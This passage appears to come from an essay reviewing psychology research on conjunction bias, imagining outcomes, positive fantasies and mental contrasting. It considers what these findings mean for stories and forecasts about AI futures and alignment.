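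Some psychologists suspected that the Linda result came from the wording, since people can understand "and" in several ways, or that it would disappear if researchers asked about frequencies, such as how many out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues report a preregistered replication of an earlier study of these explanations. They found the effect again for Linda, and no support for the idea that ambiguous wording caused it, but they did not find the effect for another character, James. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. The effect is real in some cases, but we can't assume that every added detail makes a story more believable. The replication also used descriptions of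 people, so it only indirectly supports the results on floods and invasions.

Ambiguous wording is a less likely explanation for those results, because each forecaster saw only one of the two descriptions. Those who saw the shorter one had no reason to read it as a diplomatic break without an invasion.

### Imagining an outcome

A story may not need much detail to affect people's estimates. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) described evidence that merely specifying a future outcome makes it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated a Carter victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

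In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's overall record did not differ. The effect is therefore not automatic, even for predictions about the same team.

Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no difference. If the same is true of stories about AI, an author who assumes that alignment was easy could make readers as hopeful as one who explains how people solved it. Readers' added confidence would then have nothing to do with the quality of the plan.

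Both samples were fairly small, and nobody seems to have repeated either experiment directly in recent years. But Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed a number of similar studies and found the same pattern. He argued that people who imagine a possibility temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits the facts, while neglecting alternatives that might fit just as well. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) found that people believe more in events they imagine in their own futures when those events fit what they know about their lives. Hardly anyone has personal knowledge of superintelligence to compare a story with, so these results may not carry over well.

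The experiments give some support to the Future of Life Institute's worry about dystopian films. If imagining an event makes it seem more likely, people who have watched dozens of films about murderous robots may overestimate that danger, or at least the version of it that films show. Hopeful stories could lower their estimates, but the two effects would cancel out only by luck. A better remedy is to ask people how likely separate events are, as Foresight did when it turned milestones from its scenarios into forecasting questions.

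### Whether pleasant fantasies sap effort

The organisers of these contests hoped that attractive futures would encourage people to work towards them. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, found that imagining an ideal future can have the opposite effect. They ran four experiments with American students:

- **High heels.** They asked 164 women to imagine wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined that everything about the shoes was wonderful, and half questioned whether it was. Systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when people prepare for effort, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second.
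- **An essay prize.** Fifty students imagined winning a $200 prize, with everything going either well or badly. Those with the happy fantasy rated their energy at 2.18 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the others.
- **The coming week.** Forty students imagined either an ideal week or simply the week ahead. Those who imagined an ideal week felt less energetic at once, and seven days later they reported having got less done.
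- **Thirst.** Eighty students, some of whom the researchers had made thirsty with salty crackers, read a short passage about getting a top grade or drinking iced water. Blood pressure fell most when the passage matched what they currently needed.

Kappes and Oettingen suggested that people who enjoy an imagined success feel for a while as if they already have it, and so see less need to work for it. The thirst experiment is the most relevant to readers of stories, because the students read a scene somebody else wrote. It is also slightly worrying for worldbuilders, since the readers who care most about a safe future with AI might relax the most.

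The effects were small, however. Blood pressure differed by about two points in the first experiment, and the students' fantasies accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation. The result about the following week came from 40 students' self-reports and barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. No independent team seems to have replicated the four experiments. They also concerned personal goals over minutes or days, so their results may not apply to a programmer who reads about a good 2045 and changes her career years later.

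The fantasies also left out obstacles, which good worldbuilders include. *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change* recommends mental contrasting, which means imagining the desired future and then the obstacles in its way. The contest's questions about safety and arms races could work this way, because entrants had to think about what might have prevented their happy ending. An entry that assumes alignment is easy leaves out this obstacle and is closer to the fantasy about the shoes.

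Dwelling only on the obstacles doesn't seem to work well either. *Spontaneous Goal-Related Cognition Predicts Well-Being and Real-World Goal Attainment Across Adulthood* (2026) describes both habits as incomplete, because people need to connect the future they want with the obstacles to it. This supports the organisers' view that warnings alone are not enough.

Mental contrasting can also discourage people. Those who expect to succeed commit themselves more strongly after thinking about the obstacles, but those who expect to fail tend to postpone the goal or give it up, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*. A reader who already thinks alignment is nearly hopeless may therefore finish a success story that is honest about the obstacles and decide to work on something else.
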